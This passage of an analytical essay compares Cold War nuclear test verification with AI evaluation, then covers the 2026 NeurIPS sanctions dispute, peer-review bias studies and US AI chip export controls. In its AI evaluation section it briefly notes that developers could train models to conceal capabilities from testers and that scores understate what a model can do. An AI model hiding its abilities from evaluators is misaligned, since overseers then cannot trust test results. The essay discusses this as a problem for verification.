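Officials also argued that the measurements were too rough. The government said its seismic estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Defense Department witness told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been as large as 300.

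Van der Vink and Paine reply that this misrepresents what a cheat could get away with. A 300-kiloton test has less than one chance in 40 of registering as 150 kilotons or below, and is just as likely to register as more than 600. If the errors in different tests are independent, the chance that two such tests would both register as 150 or below is less than one in 1,600. A country developing weapons would need more than one large test, and it could not tell in advance whether the error would make a test look smaller or larger.

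Their argument is right for random errors but not for a wrong correction, which shifts every reading from a site in the same direction, so taking more readings does not reduce the error. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the most useful single step was to calibrate the test sites by recording explosions there whose yields both sides knew.

In June 1988 William Burns, who headed the US arms control agency, told Congress that the United States aimed to verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt but could not yet do so. "That is why we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating", he said. Merton's organized skepticism would have allowed Burns to withhold belief in the Soviet claim, but he wrongly treated the inability to confirm it as evidence that it was false.

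Van der Vink and Paine think the dispute was mostly a way to delay a complete test ban, which the Reagan and Bush administrations did not want. They were hardly neutral, since van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group that was running its own monitoring project in Kazakhstan. But they quote a former Pentagon official who wrote in 1988 that opponents of a ban welcomed time spent on monitoring methods that would be useless for enforcing it. They argue more generally that the agencies that judged whether the United States could verify a treaty also opposed further limits on testing.

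### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground explosions because the Soviet Union had refused an American demand for up to five inspections a year on its territory. *An appreciation* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025) describes how this changed. In August 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped Soviet nuclear testing and invited the United States to do the same. That October Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, told the American physicist Frank von Hippel that foreigners could put seismometers around the Semipalatinsk test site. Thomas Cochran persuaded the Natural Resources Defense Council to propose monitoring both countries' sites, and Velikhov signed an agreement with the council in May 1986. There was strong opposition in the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, but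 the Americans moved fast and were already taking measurements in July. The account is a tribute to Velikhov by people who worked with him, and it may give individuals a little too much credit.

*A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) is the participating scientists' own account of the project. They opened the first of three stations on 9 July 1986 and planned three similar ones around the Nevada site. Workers lowered instruments into holes drilled 70 to 100 metres deep in granite, where there is less noise from wind and traffic. Soviet staff lived at the stations, and visiting Americans stayed at the network's headquarters in Karkaralinsk. Both sides could use the data. American foundations paid most of the US share of the costs.

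The Soviet Union was not testing when the stations opened, so they could not record a nuclear explosion at Semipalatinsk. They could still record earthquakes and measure how well the local rock carried seismic waves, which was the central question in the dispute about the correction. In September 1987 the two sides also set off chemical explosions of known size in Kazakhstan. Khalturin and colleagues list two 9-ton charges with magnitudes of 3.05 and 3.1. They also list a 20-ton charge that blew out of the ground and registered only 2.7, which shows that the amount of explosive alone is not enough to predict the signal.

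In August 1986 Congressman Edward Markey displayed the first seismogram in the House of Representatives. The House voted for a one-year halt to American tests above one kiloton if the Soviet Union kept up its own halt. In 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey set up twelve stations in the Soviet Union. The Reagan White House rejected the plan while a Defense Department official was complaining that seismologists had "no hard data" on Soviet explosions.

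The United States had passed up such data before. In 1979 American negotiators offered to build a seismic station in the Russian city of Obninsk. By the time the Soviets accepted, the United States had tightened its controls on technology exports because of the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan, and it decided it could not supply the equipment. The controls, which were meant to keep technology from the Soviets, also stopped Americans from checking on Soviet tests.

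### Measuring each other's explosions

President Reagan preferred a method called CORRTEX, which requires people at the test site. Technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and technicians calculate the yield from how fast the cable shortens and the properties of the rock. The administration said the method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3.

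CORRTEX depended on judgement more than its supporters admitted. For an American test of 62 kilotons in granite, analysts got an average of 110 kilotons when they used 4.5 milliseconds of data and 60 when they used 3.7 milliseconds. They could choose the better window because they had experience with tests of that size in that rock, which they lacked for Soviet sites. An error of one metre in the distance between the bomb and the cable could change an estimate by about 50 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that well-calibrated seismology would be about as accurate as CORRTEX and would not require a foreign crew at every test. The one great advantage of CORRTEX was that it could supply the known yield seismologists needed for calibration without the measuring country having to take the other's word for it.

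According to the Reagan Library (1988), the two countries agreed at their Washington summit in December 1987 to design a Joint Verification Experiment. Each would explode one bomb at its own test site with both teams present. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab* explains that each team brought its own equipment to both explosions so the scientists could compare their methods on the same explosions. The Nevada test took place on 17 August 1988 and the Semipalatinsk test in September. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* put the cost of the Nevada test at $25 million and reported that the Americans were seeing Soviet yields and rock samples for the first time. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, later said that getting to know American nuclear physicists had mattered more than the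 monitoring procedures.

The Nevada result was awkward for Washington. Newspapers reported that CORRTEX had measured the American bomb at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. An American ambassador said the yield was "clearly below" the limit and that neither side had a problem with it. The Soviet news agency TASS pointed out that Soviet seismic stations, which used the method the Americans distrusted, had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield.

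The ambassador may well have been right, since the readings were within the method's stated error and American officials knew what yield their designers had intended. But Soviet officials also knew the intended yields of their own bombs, and for years Washington had treated readings somewhat above 150 kilotons from Kazakhstan as signs of a likely violation. Universalism forbids excusing such a reading at home while condemning it abroad.

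The Soviet Union gave the United States the yields of five past tests and, by several accounts, was willing to publish them along with the yield of its test in the joint experiment. The US government refused to release them. In 1989, however, a Soviet journal listed the yields of many explosions, and independent seismologists compared four of them with recordings made in Norway of Lg waves, which travel through the Earth's crust. All four points fell within the factor of 1.3 that the administration claimed for CORRTEX. Four points are few, but they allowed people outside both governments to check the claim.

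In its February 1990 report to Congress on Soviet compliance, the Bush administration dropped the charge of "likely" violations but did not fully retract it, saying only that "past evidence suggested" that some tests had exceeded the limit. After the two governments negotiated detailed rules for verifying the size of future tests, the Senate unanimously approved ratification on 25 September 1990.

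Better measurements were only part of the reason. The Cold War was ending, and a Soviet official told Paine that Moscow had accepted American wishes on testing to avoid endangering agreements on other weapons. The timing of the scientists' visits to each other's test sites depended on politics. Once they were there, the explosions gave them evidence they could agree on, which a diplomatic compromise could not have provided.

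### What AI evaluation has and lacks

Yield is a physical quantity, and the two governments never disagreed about what a kiloton was. They had also fixed the limit years before the readings they quarrelled over. P waves, Rayleigh waves and crushed cables can all be used to estimate yield, so an error in one method shows up as a conflict with the others. That is how Evernden and Marsh could tell that the official correction was too small. AI evaluators can also produce numbers, such as the share of dangerous requests that a model answers, but dangerousness has no unit, and two tests of a model's ability to help with weapons may disagree because they measure different things.

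A bomb also releases all its energy at once, whereas a model's score depends on the tester's effort, instructions and tools, and on the number of attempts. A low score may mean only that a better tester would have got more out of the model. A country can hide some of a bomb's yield by exploding it in a large enough cavity, which may make the signal 70 times weaker at low frequencies. But according to the Office of Technology Assessment, nobody could secretly dig a cavity big enough to muffle much more than 10 kilotons, so this method could not hide a test above 150 kilotons. AI evaluators have no comparable upper bound on how much ability a developer could train a model to conceal.

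Calibration is more feasible. American and Chinese testers could run their separate tests on the same open-weight model and compare the results before either side tested a model in dispute. If one side's grading or translation shifted every score, as Nevada's rock shifted the yield estimates, they would see it in the comparison. But the calibration would not last as well, because a new AI model may respond to a test quite differently from the one used for calibration, while the rock under Semipalatinsk stays the same from one test to the next.

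Measurements are easier to repeat on open-weight models than on bombs, because a bomb explodes only once and testers can run the same model as often as they like. Closed models are much harder to measure. *Teleseismic Monitoring of Underground Nuclear Explosions at the Nevada Test Site* reports that Soviet seismologists began continuous monitoring of the Nevada site in 1960 from Borovoye, a station 10,000 kilometres away. They needed nobody's permission. A closed model sends out nothing like a seismic wave, and any proposal for verifying an AI agreement has to make up for that.

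Secrecy also makes AI harder to test than bombs. A seismometer in Kazakhstan could measure the size of an explosion while revealing very little about how the bomb worked, so each side could let the other take measurements without handing over its designs. But to find out whether an AI model can help build a biological weapon, testers have to ask it detailed questions about such weapons, and neither government would want the other to have those questions or any good answers.

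## The NeurIPS sanctions rule of March 2026

Most academic AI research is public, and scientists in rival countries review one another's papers before a journal or conference accepts them. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the most important venues for this. In March 2026 its organisers announced that they could not review papers from institutions under US sanctions, and linked to a government search tool that covered more organisations than the law required. Two large Chinese scientific bodies turned against the conference, and the organisers apologised and narrowed the rule four days after publishing it.

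A non-profit foundation registered in California runs NeurIPS, so US law binds the organisers wherever the conference meets. For the 2025 conference, NeurIPS (2025) reported 21,575 submissions, 5,290 accepted papers and 21,921 volunteer technical reviewers.

### From the handbook to the apology

The foundation published its handbook for authors and reviewers on Monday 23 March. The organisers wrote that American law forbade them to provide "services", in which they included peer review, editing and publishing, to "individuals representing sanctioned institutions". The handbook linked to a search tool of the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that enforces economic sanctions. According to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026), NeurIPS had never before explicitly tied submissions to sanctions.

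On Wednesday the China Computer Federation (CCF), a national society of computer scientists, urged colleagues across the country to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and submitting papers to it. *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!* (詹, 2026) reported that the CCF accused NeurIPS of politicising academic exchange and demanded equal rights for all institutions. The CCF also threatened to remove NeurIPS from its directory of recommended conferences if the organisers did not correct the rule promptly.

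The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, joined the protest on Thursday. *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) quotes its complaint that the rule "introduces political hegemony into academic exchanges". CAST called science a commonwealth of humanity, which is close to what Merton wrote in 1942. Some of the protest came from outside China. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reports that Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore with no ties to a listed institution, refused to review for the conference that year.

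On Friday 27 March, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) announced in its *Statement* (2026) that it was no longer taking applications for money to attend NeurIPS 2026. It redirected the funds to Chinese conferences, or to international ones that respect Chinese scholars. Scientists applying for CAST projects could no longer list a NeurIPS 2026 paper among their representative achievements. CAST would still recognise the influence of such a paper, but only if the relevant Chinese scientific society had also evaluated it after NeurIPS's own review.

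NeurIPS (2026) apologised the same day. The organisers said they had linked to a tool covering "a significantly broader set of restrictions" than they had to follow, and blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers. CAST probably acted first, because Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news service, reported its measures at 11:06 on Friday morning, when it was still Thursday evening in California.

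### Which lists, and whom they would have excluded

OFAC's tool searches several lists at once, and their legal effects are very different. The strictest list names Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons (SDNs). OFAC freezes their American assets and forbids Americans almost all dealings with them. Another list names companies that the US government links to China's military industry, and it only stops Americans from trading in those companies' securities. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), a commentary that appeared the day after the apology, says the main technical error was mixing up these two lists. A ban on buying Huawei's securities does not stop an American from reviewing a Huawei engineer's paper.

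The Commerce Department keeps a third list, the Entity List, for export controls. OFAC's tool does not search it, but some reports confused it with the others. In its first report, Yicai said NeurIPS had excluded institutions on the "entity list", while Tang, also writing for Yicai, named the SDN list.

| List | What it restricts | Examples from China | Barred on 23 March? | Barred after 27 March? |
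| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SDN list (Treasury) | Almost all dealings with Americans | About 873 entities, by Tang's count | Yes | Yes |
| Military-industrial list (Treasury) | American trading in the companies' securities | Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC, SenseTime, Megvii, CloudWalk | Yes | No |
| Entity List (Commerce) | Exports to the listed organisation | Huawei, Harbin Institute of Technology, Beihang University | Only if also on a Treasury list | Only if also an SDN |

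The change mattered most to the companies in the second row, several of which do a lot of AI research. Reuters noted that Huawei had earlier sponsored NeurIPS. The SDN list is broader than The Wire China, an American magazine about the Chinese economy, suggests when it describes the list as one for drug traffickers and terrorist groups. It also includes firms that Washington accuses of trading with Iran or supplying the Russian army. If Tang's count is right, the corrected rule still excludes hundreds of Chinese organisations, although few are likely to write papers on machine learning.

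Neither version of the rule mentioned nationality. On 23 March, a Canadian in one of Huawei's foreign laboratories would have lost the right to submit, while a Chinese professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing would have kept it. Still, the first version broke Merton's rule on careers by turning competent people away. It also excluded their claims before anyone had reviewed them.

The current rule, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, bars Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs) and anyone the organisers reasonably believe represents or is "affiliated with" one. It does not define affiliation, so a professor who consults for a listed company one day a week can't be sure they are eligible. The organisers also wrongly place the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) in the State Department rather than the Treasury.

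They write that the law "strictly" prohibits reviewing an SDN's paper, but the law is less clear than that. Americans may not provide services to SDNs, but *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* points out that no court has decided whether peer review is a service. US sanctions law exempts information and informational materials, but the exemption covers finished works and may not cover help improving them. In a 2024 settlement, OFAC accepted that letting sanctioned people speak at a public conference was not a forbidden service, though only under narrow conditions. The Transmitter reports that in 2004 OFAC stopped requiring journals to get permission to edit papers from embargoed countries such as Iran and Cuba, but that decision concerned authors in whole countries rather than named SDNs.

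OFAC can fine an organisation for an accidental violation, so a conference has good reason not to test the point in court. But it could ask for an exemption, and Yasser Roudi, a professor at King's College London who was born in Iran, told The Transmitter that the organisers should at least have said whether they had done so.

### Huawei and the IEEE in 2019

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an American professional society that publishes many of the world's engineering journals, faced a similar dispute in 2019. After the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List that May, the IEEE stopped using Huawei employees as reviewers and editors. Huawei employees could still submit papers and attend conferences. The CCF protested then too. The IEEE lifted the limits in early June, after the Commerce Department clarified that its export rules, which exempt fundamental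 research, did not apply to peer review.

The IEEE had barred Huawei's engineers from reviewing other people's papers but continued to review Huawei's own. NeurIPS refused to review Huawei's papers at all. The IEEE's rule is easier to defend on security grounds, since reviewers see work before it is public. Authors who submit a paper mostly give information away and get back a few pages of criticism, so a government worried about losing secrets to Huawei should be glad to see Huawei publish.

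The two disputes also ended differently. In 2019 the government that wrote the restriction explained that it did not apply. In 2026 OFAC issued no such clarification, and the foundation changed its view of what the law required. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* considers the 2026 fix more fragile, because the foundation could change its view again if OFAC enforced its rules more strictly.

### Chinese participation after the apology

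Despite the apology, CAST was still refusing to count NeurIPS 2026 papers in April, according to The Wire China, and there is no sign that it has relented since. The refusal applies only to the 2026 conference, so CAST will have to decide whether to renew it for 2027.

The CCF seems to have been more easily satisfied, since it had threatened to act only if NeurIPS failed to correct the rule. A Shanghai Jiao Tong University page, *CCF推荐的国际学术会议 (软件工程 + 人工智能)*, lists NeurIPS in the federation's top rank and gives the conference's May 2026 deadlines. This is only weak evidence that the CCF never removed the conference, because the page may be out of date.

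It is still unclear how many Chinese authors stayed away. A Chinese scientist who had been a NeurIPS area chair, overseeing reviewers, told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" and damage their careers. Another researcher was undecided, partly because his co-authors worked in several countries and had different interests. Both spoke anonymously in the weeks after the dispute, and researchers who planned in April to skip the conference may have changed their minds before the May deadline.

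Submissions to another conference give some reason to doubt a mass withdrawal. The CCF had downgraded the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in its rankings, but *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, from the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), reports that this did not lead Chinese scholars to submit less in 2026. They submitted more papers than anyone else, and visa problems kept many from attending. However, a lower ranking is a milder deterrent than a public call to boycott, so NeurIPS may have lost more submissions.

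NeurIPS 2026 opens in Sydney on 6 December, with smaller sites in Atlanta and Paris, and attendance figures will come later. Some prominent Chinese scientists are taking part. Liu Tie-Yan is the first invited speaker from a mainland university or research institute, according to *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (网易 [NetEase], 2026), and Yisen Wang of Peking University is a tutorial chair. But invited speakers depend much less on CAST's money and recognition than doctoral students do, so a quiet boycott would show up first among junior authors.

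### What reviewers do when they know the author

Eligible papers must still pass review, which is double-blind under the current handbook (NeurIPS, 2026), meaning that authors and reviewers are not told each other's names. The organisers may reject a paper because of its author's employer, but they try to hide that employer from the people who judge the paper's merits. This does not always work, because authors may post a version online under their own names.

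Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin, in *Reviewer Bias in Single- Versus Double-Blind Peer Review* (2017), tested whether reviewers judge papers differently when they know who wrote them. At a computer science conference on web search and data mining with about 500 submissions, four people reviewed each paper. Two could see the authors' names and institutions, and two could not. The researchers used the blinded reviewers' scores as a measure of quality, then checked whether the other two reviewers favoured certain authors more than quality would explain.

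Reviewers who saw the names had 2.10 times the odds of recommending a paper from a top company, 1.63 times for a paper by a famous author and 1.58 times for one from a top university. A paper that would otherwise have had a 25 per cent chance of a favourable recommendation would have about a 41 per cent chance if it came from a top company, and about 35 per cent if it came from a famous author or a top university. The study found no significant advantage for papers from the United States or from the reviewer's own country.

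In *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019), Ivan Stelmakh, Nihar Shah and Aarti Singh criticised the study's statistics. Two blinded reviewers give only a rough measure of a paper's quality. If famous authors do write better papers on average, that measure will miss some of the extra quality, and the analysis will count it as bias. The objection casts doubt on the exact figures, but it does less to explain why studies with other designs also find that authors' names matter.

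*Nobel and Novice* (2022), by Jürgen Huber and colleagues, avoids the problem by using a single paper. Huber's team invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name, some saw only Inoua's and some saw neither. Rejection rates were 23 per cent with Smith's name, 48 per cent with no name and 65 per cent with Inoua's. Every group read the same text, so the gap can't reflect the quality of the paper.

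The gap between Smith's name and no name is good evidence of status bias, but the gap between no name and Inoua's is harder to interpret. Inoua was little known, and his unfamiliar African name may also have made some reviewers think of a foreign author. The experiment can't separate these effects because it didn't include an unknown author with an English name. It also used only one paper, by a laureate who is unusually famous in the field.

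In *Does Double-Blind Peer Review Reduce Bias?* (2022), Mengyi Sun, Jainabou Barry Danfa and Misha Teplitskiy studied 5,027 submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference that switched to double-blind review in 2018. Scores for the most prestigious authors fell after the switch, but decisions hardly changed because many of their papers were good enough to be accepted anyway. The study compared reviews over time and was not a randomised experiment, so other changes in the field may have affected the results.

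Charles Fox, Jennifer Meyer and Emilie Aimé ran a randomised trial at the journal *Functional Ecology*, which they report in *Double-Blind Peer Review Affects Reviewer Ratings and Editor Decisions at an Ecology Journal* (2023). Authors from richer countries, and from countries where people speak better English, did better when reviewers knew who they were. Authors from other countries did about equally well either way. An author's country therefore seems to have affected the judgement of papers, by helping some authors rather than hurting others. Reviewers of AI papers might behave differently, since an ecology journal has no obvious stake in the rivalry between the US and China.

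Bias can also appear after publication. In *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?* (2022), Shumin Qiu, Claudia Steinwender and Pierre Azoulay studied elite researchers in chemistry, a field in which China has long been strong. Chinese papers received about half as many citations from the United States as papers from other foreign countries, and 28 per cent fewer after the economists adjusted for quality. American chemists may be prejudiced, or they may know less about Chinese work. The same two explanations were possible for citation patterns during the First World War, when ignorance turned out to matter more. Quality is also hard to measure without relying on citations, which may themselves be biased.

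In *Paper Tiger?* (2024), the same three economists measured how much scientists favour work from their own country. They estimated how many citations each country would give its own papers based on its size alone, and counted any excess as home bias. China had the largest home bias of the major countries in nearly every field. After correcting for home bias, they ranked China fourth in citations, behind the United States, Britain and Germany. American neglect of Chinese work and Chinese preference for it could well reinforce each other, since people mostly cite what their colleagues are reading.

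These studies suggest that hiding names is worthwhile, more because of status than nationality. AI evaluations could use the same method. People who grade a model's answers for danger do not need to know whether the model is American or Chinese, so the tester can remove its name from the answers before grading starts.

### A mistake or a show of power

The organisers' explanation for the rule is believable. The first version gained the foundation nothing, shut out a former sponsor and offended people whom the conference needs. Nothing suggests that an American official asked for it. The foundation also places OFAC in the wrong government department, so it could have linked to the wrong list by mistake too. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, told The Transmitter that the original policy would have been "pointless and self-destructive", which fits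 a mistake better than a deliberate policy.

But the error happened because lawyers were trying to make sure the conference complied with American sanctions, and they still have to do that after the correction. The US government can therefore affect who submits to NeurIPS by adding a name to a sanctions list, without giving the conference any instructions. Over-caution is also common. A computer science professor at an American public university told The Wire China that everyone overreacts "in order to be on the safe side".

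Chinese institutions had influence of a different kind, because NeurIPS needs Chinese papers and reviewers. How much it needs them depends on the method of counting. For the mapping project AI World, Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) analysed every paper accepted to the 2025 conference and found that Chinese and American institutions accounted for a large share of authorships. According to The Wire China, the project also found that China had overtaken the United States in papers presented and that Tsinghua had replaced Google as the largest contributor. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* puts mainland institutions' share of accepted papers at only 12 to 15 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with a Chinese lead over the United States. It also cites an estimate by The Economist that about half of the 2025 papers involved at least one researcher with a Chinese academic background, though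 many such researchers work abroad and would not lose CAST's recognition.

The CCF may have had more leverage through reviewers than through papers. A conference can make up for fewer submissions by accepting a larger share of them, but if it loses thousands of reviewers, it has to overload the rest or lower its standards. Chinese scientists had little formal say in the decision. According to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*, the foundation's 2025 board had no member from a mainland institution, so refusing to work was one of the few ways they could pressure it.

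Researchers in other countries had also objected, and the original link was hard to defend legally, so it would overstate Beijing's role to say that it forced the change. The commentary stresses that neither the CCF nor CAST had issued a government order. That distinction is less clear for CAST, an official mass organisation led by the Communist Party, whose decisions about funding and recognition affect scientists' careers. CAST also went beyond protest by withdrawing recognition from authors who had no part in writing the rule. By Merton's standard this was a poor way to defend universal science, because CAST gave no scientific reason to think that a NeurIPS 2026 paper was worse than one from 2025.

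The mistake explains why the first rule was so broad, but both states could already influence the conference. American law can exclude an institution, and Chinese career rules can discourage Chinese scientists from attending. The pressure from China may last longer. The Wire China reported that CAST and other national bodies had asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to become more competitive, and Lijun Wu, a Chinese member of the NeurIPS 2026 organising committee, wrote online that "we cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others". Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who analysed 1.4 million publications, found that Chinese-American collaboration in AI had peaked in 2019, so it was already declining before the rule.

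OFAC could remove much of the remaining uncertainty by stating whether reviewing an SDN's paper is a forbidden service. It changed its position on editing in 2004, and the Commerce Department took only a few weeks to clarify its rules for the IEEE. With a clear answer, the next conference would not have to guess what the law requires, though that would not by itself bring Chinese authors back.

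## US export controls on AI chips and computing power

The NeurIPS dispute was about papers, but the US government puts much tighter limits on the chips that companies and universities use to train and run AI models. Since October 2022, American sellers have needed a licence to send the most powerful chips to China. Since 19 November 2026, the government has also restricted the computing power that data centres in other countries can rent to Chinese companies.

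Critics argue that the controls destroy trust and make it harder for the two countries to check each other's AI systems. The controls affect who can build frontier models, but their effect on who can test them is smaller and much less well documented.

### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which goods need an export licence and who gets one. The seller has to apply, not the buyer.

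BIS classifies AI chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. Data centre chips need a licence for export to China if their TPP is 4,800 or more, and some compact chips need one at a lower TPP.

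The first rule, from October 2022, restricted chips partly by how fast they exchange data with other chips, and Nvidia soon designed versions for China with slower connections. BIS changed the test a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, the update kept the licence requirement for all of China and made sellers notify the government about some chips just below the limit. It also covered sales to any company headquartered in China, wherever it operates. BIS repeated this point in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), perhaps because some sellers were still supplying Chinese subsidiaries abroad.

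The Biden administration tightened the rules twice more before it left office. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to more goods made abroad with American technology. In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set up a worldwide licensing system and, for the first time, controlled the weights of some advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework.

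These rules left a large gap. A Chinese company could not buy controlled chips for a data centre in Malaysia, but it could rent the same chips from a Malaysian company. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, traces the gap to a 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing power over a network is not an export. BIS confirmed the opinion in 2014, long before companies trained large AI models in rented data centres.

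The rule of 19 November 2026 narrows the gap by regulating the chips rather than the rental of computing power. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers a controlled chip now needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million, in one data centre or several linked ones. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or 15,800 each, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 chips of the H200's class.

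Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS thinks buyers there may pass the chips on. American companies in those countries are exempt from this requirement. The rule formally abolishes most of the 2025 framework, including the control on model weights.

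| What a Chinese company wants to do | Position since 19 November 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Buy H200 chips for use in China | BIS considers each application on its merits |
| Buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for use in China | BIS presumes that it will refuse |
| Buy H200 chips for its own data centre abroad | BIS presumes that it will refuse |
| Rent 700 H200 chips in a foreign data centre with no other Chinese customers | Below the new threshold |
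| Rent 10,000 H200 chips in a foreign data centre | The chips need a licence |

### What China may buy, and what Congress may forbid

President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales of the H200 to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed. The seller has to show that the sale will not delay American customers' orders, and has to list any remote users in China, Russia and several other countries. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received. Under the rule, a Chinese company can get an H200 more easily for a site in Beijing than for one in Singapore.

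An independent laboratory has to test a sample of every shipment before it leaves the United States. Chips made abroad would therefore have to enter the country first, and *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that they would presumably be subject to a 25 per cent tariff.

BIS writes that such laboratories are credible because they have no ties to manufacturers or suppliers. But BIS also requires the laboratory to have its headquarters in the United States, test the chips there and have no Chinese parent company. The test must therefore use impersonal criteria, but only American laboratories may carry it out. This does little harm with chips, since a Chinese buyer can measure an H200 after it arrives. The same arrangement would be much worse for a closed AI model, which the other country never receives and so cannot retest.

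Few H200s are reaching China through this route now. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s and told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it made $2.4 billion there in the last quarter from less advanced chips.

Congress may tighten the rules further through the defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions, which Cooper and Burke (2026) compare in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a set of chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

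Faisal describes three bills, none of which was law on 4 December. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would require sellers to track the location of exported chips or monitor their inventory. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines, and would give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls. The president offered China the H200, but if the AI Overwatch Act passes, he will not be able to offer it Blackwell chips during the ban.

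### The old line between goods and knowledge

American policy has long treated machines and scientific knowledge differently. Merton's essay made a similar distinction. But in the early 1980s American officials began applying export law to scientific exchange. In 1980 the Commerce Department told the American Vacuum Society that scientists from the Soviet bloc would need an export licence to attend a small meeting on computer memory, and the society withdrew their invitations.

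The National Academy of Sciences responded with a panel under Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University. In its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the panel accepted that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology, but found that universities and open scientific exchange had contributed very little to the loss. The panel thought the United States would stay ahead by doing better research, and that secrecy would slow this research.

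The panel recommended leaving most university research alone and classifying the little that needed secrecy. In between, it would allow limited restrictions only in a field that met four conditions:

- The field is developing rapidly, and little time passes between basic science and application.
- It has direct military uses, or has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
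- Sharing it would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

With China in place of the Soviet Union, know-how for making the best AI chips meets these conditions fairly well, because the expertise is concentrated in the United States and a few friendly countries. AI research in general does not meet the last condition. Chinese institutions produce a large share of the papers at NeurIPS, so an American who stops working with them mostly loses access to knowledge that China already has.

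President Reagan adopted much of the panel's approach in September 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It states that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted", and defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Under the directive, if the government needs to control such results, it should classify them. Export rules likewise exempt published information, so an American can email a published AI paper to Beijing without a licence.

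NSDD-189's definition of fundamental research fits AI companies badly because it excludes proprietary research, and the frontier companies now keep much of what they learn about their models unpublished. A foreign evaluator would need this knowledge to check a closed model properly, but NSDD-189 only protects scientists who want to share their work and does not require companies to share theirs.

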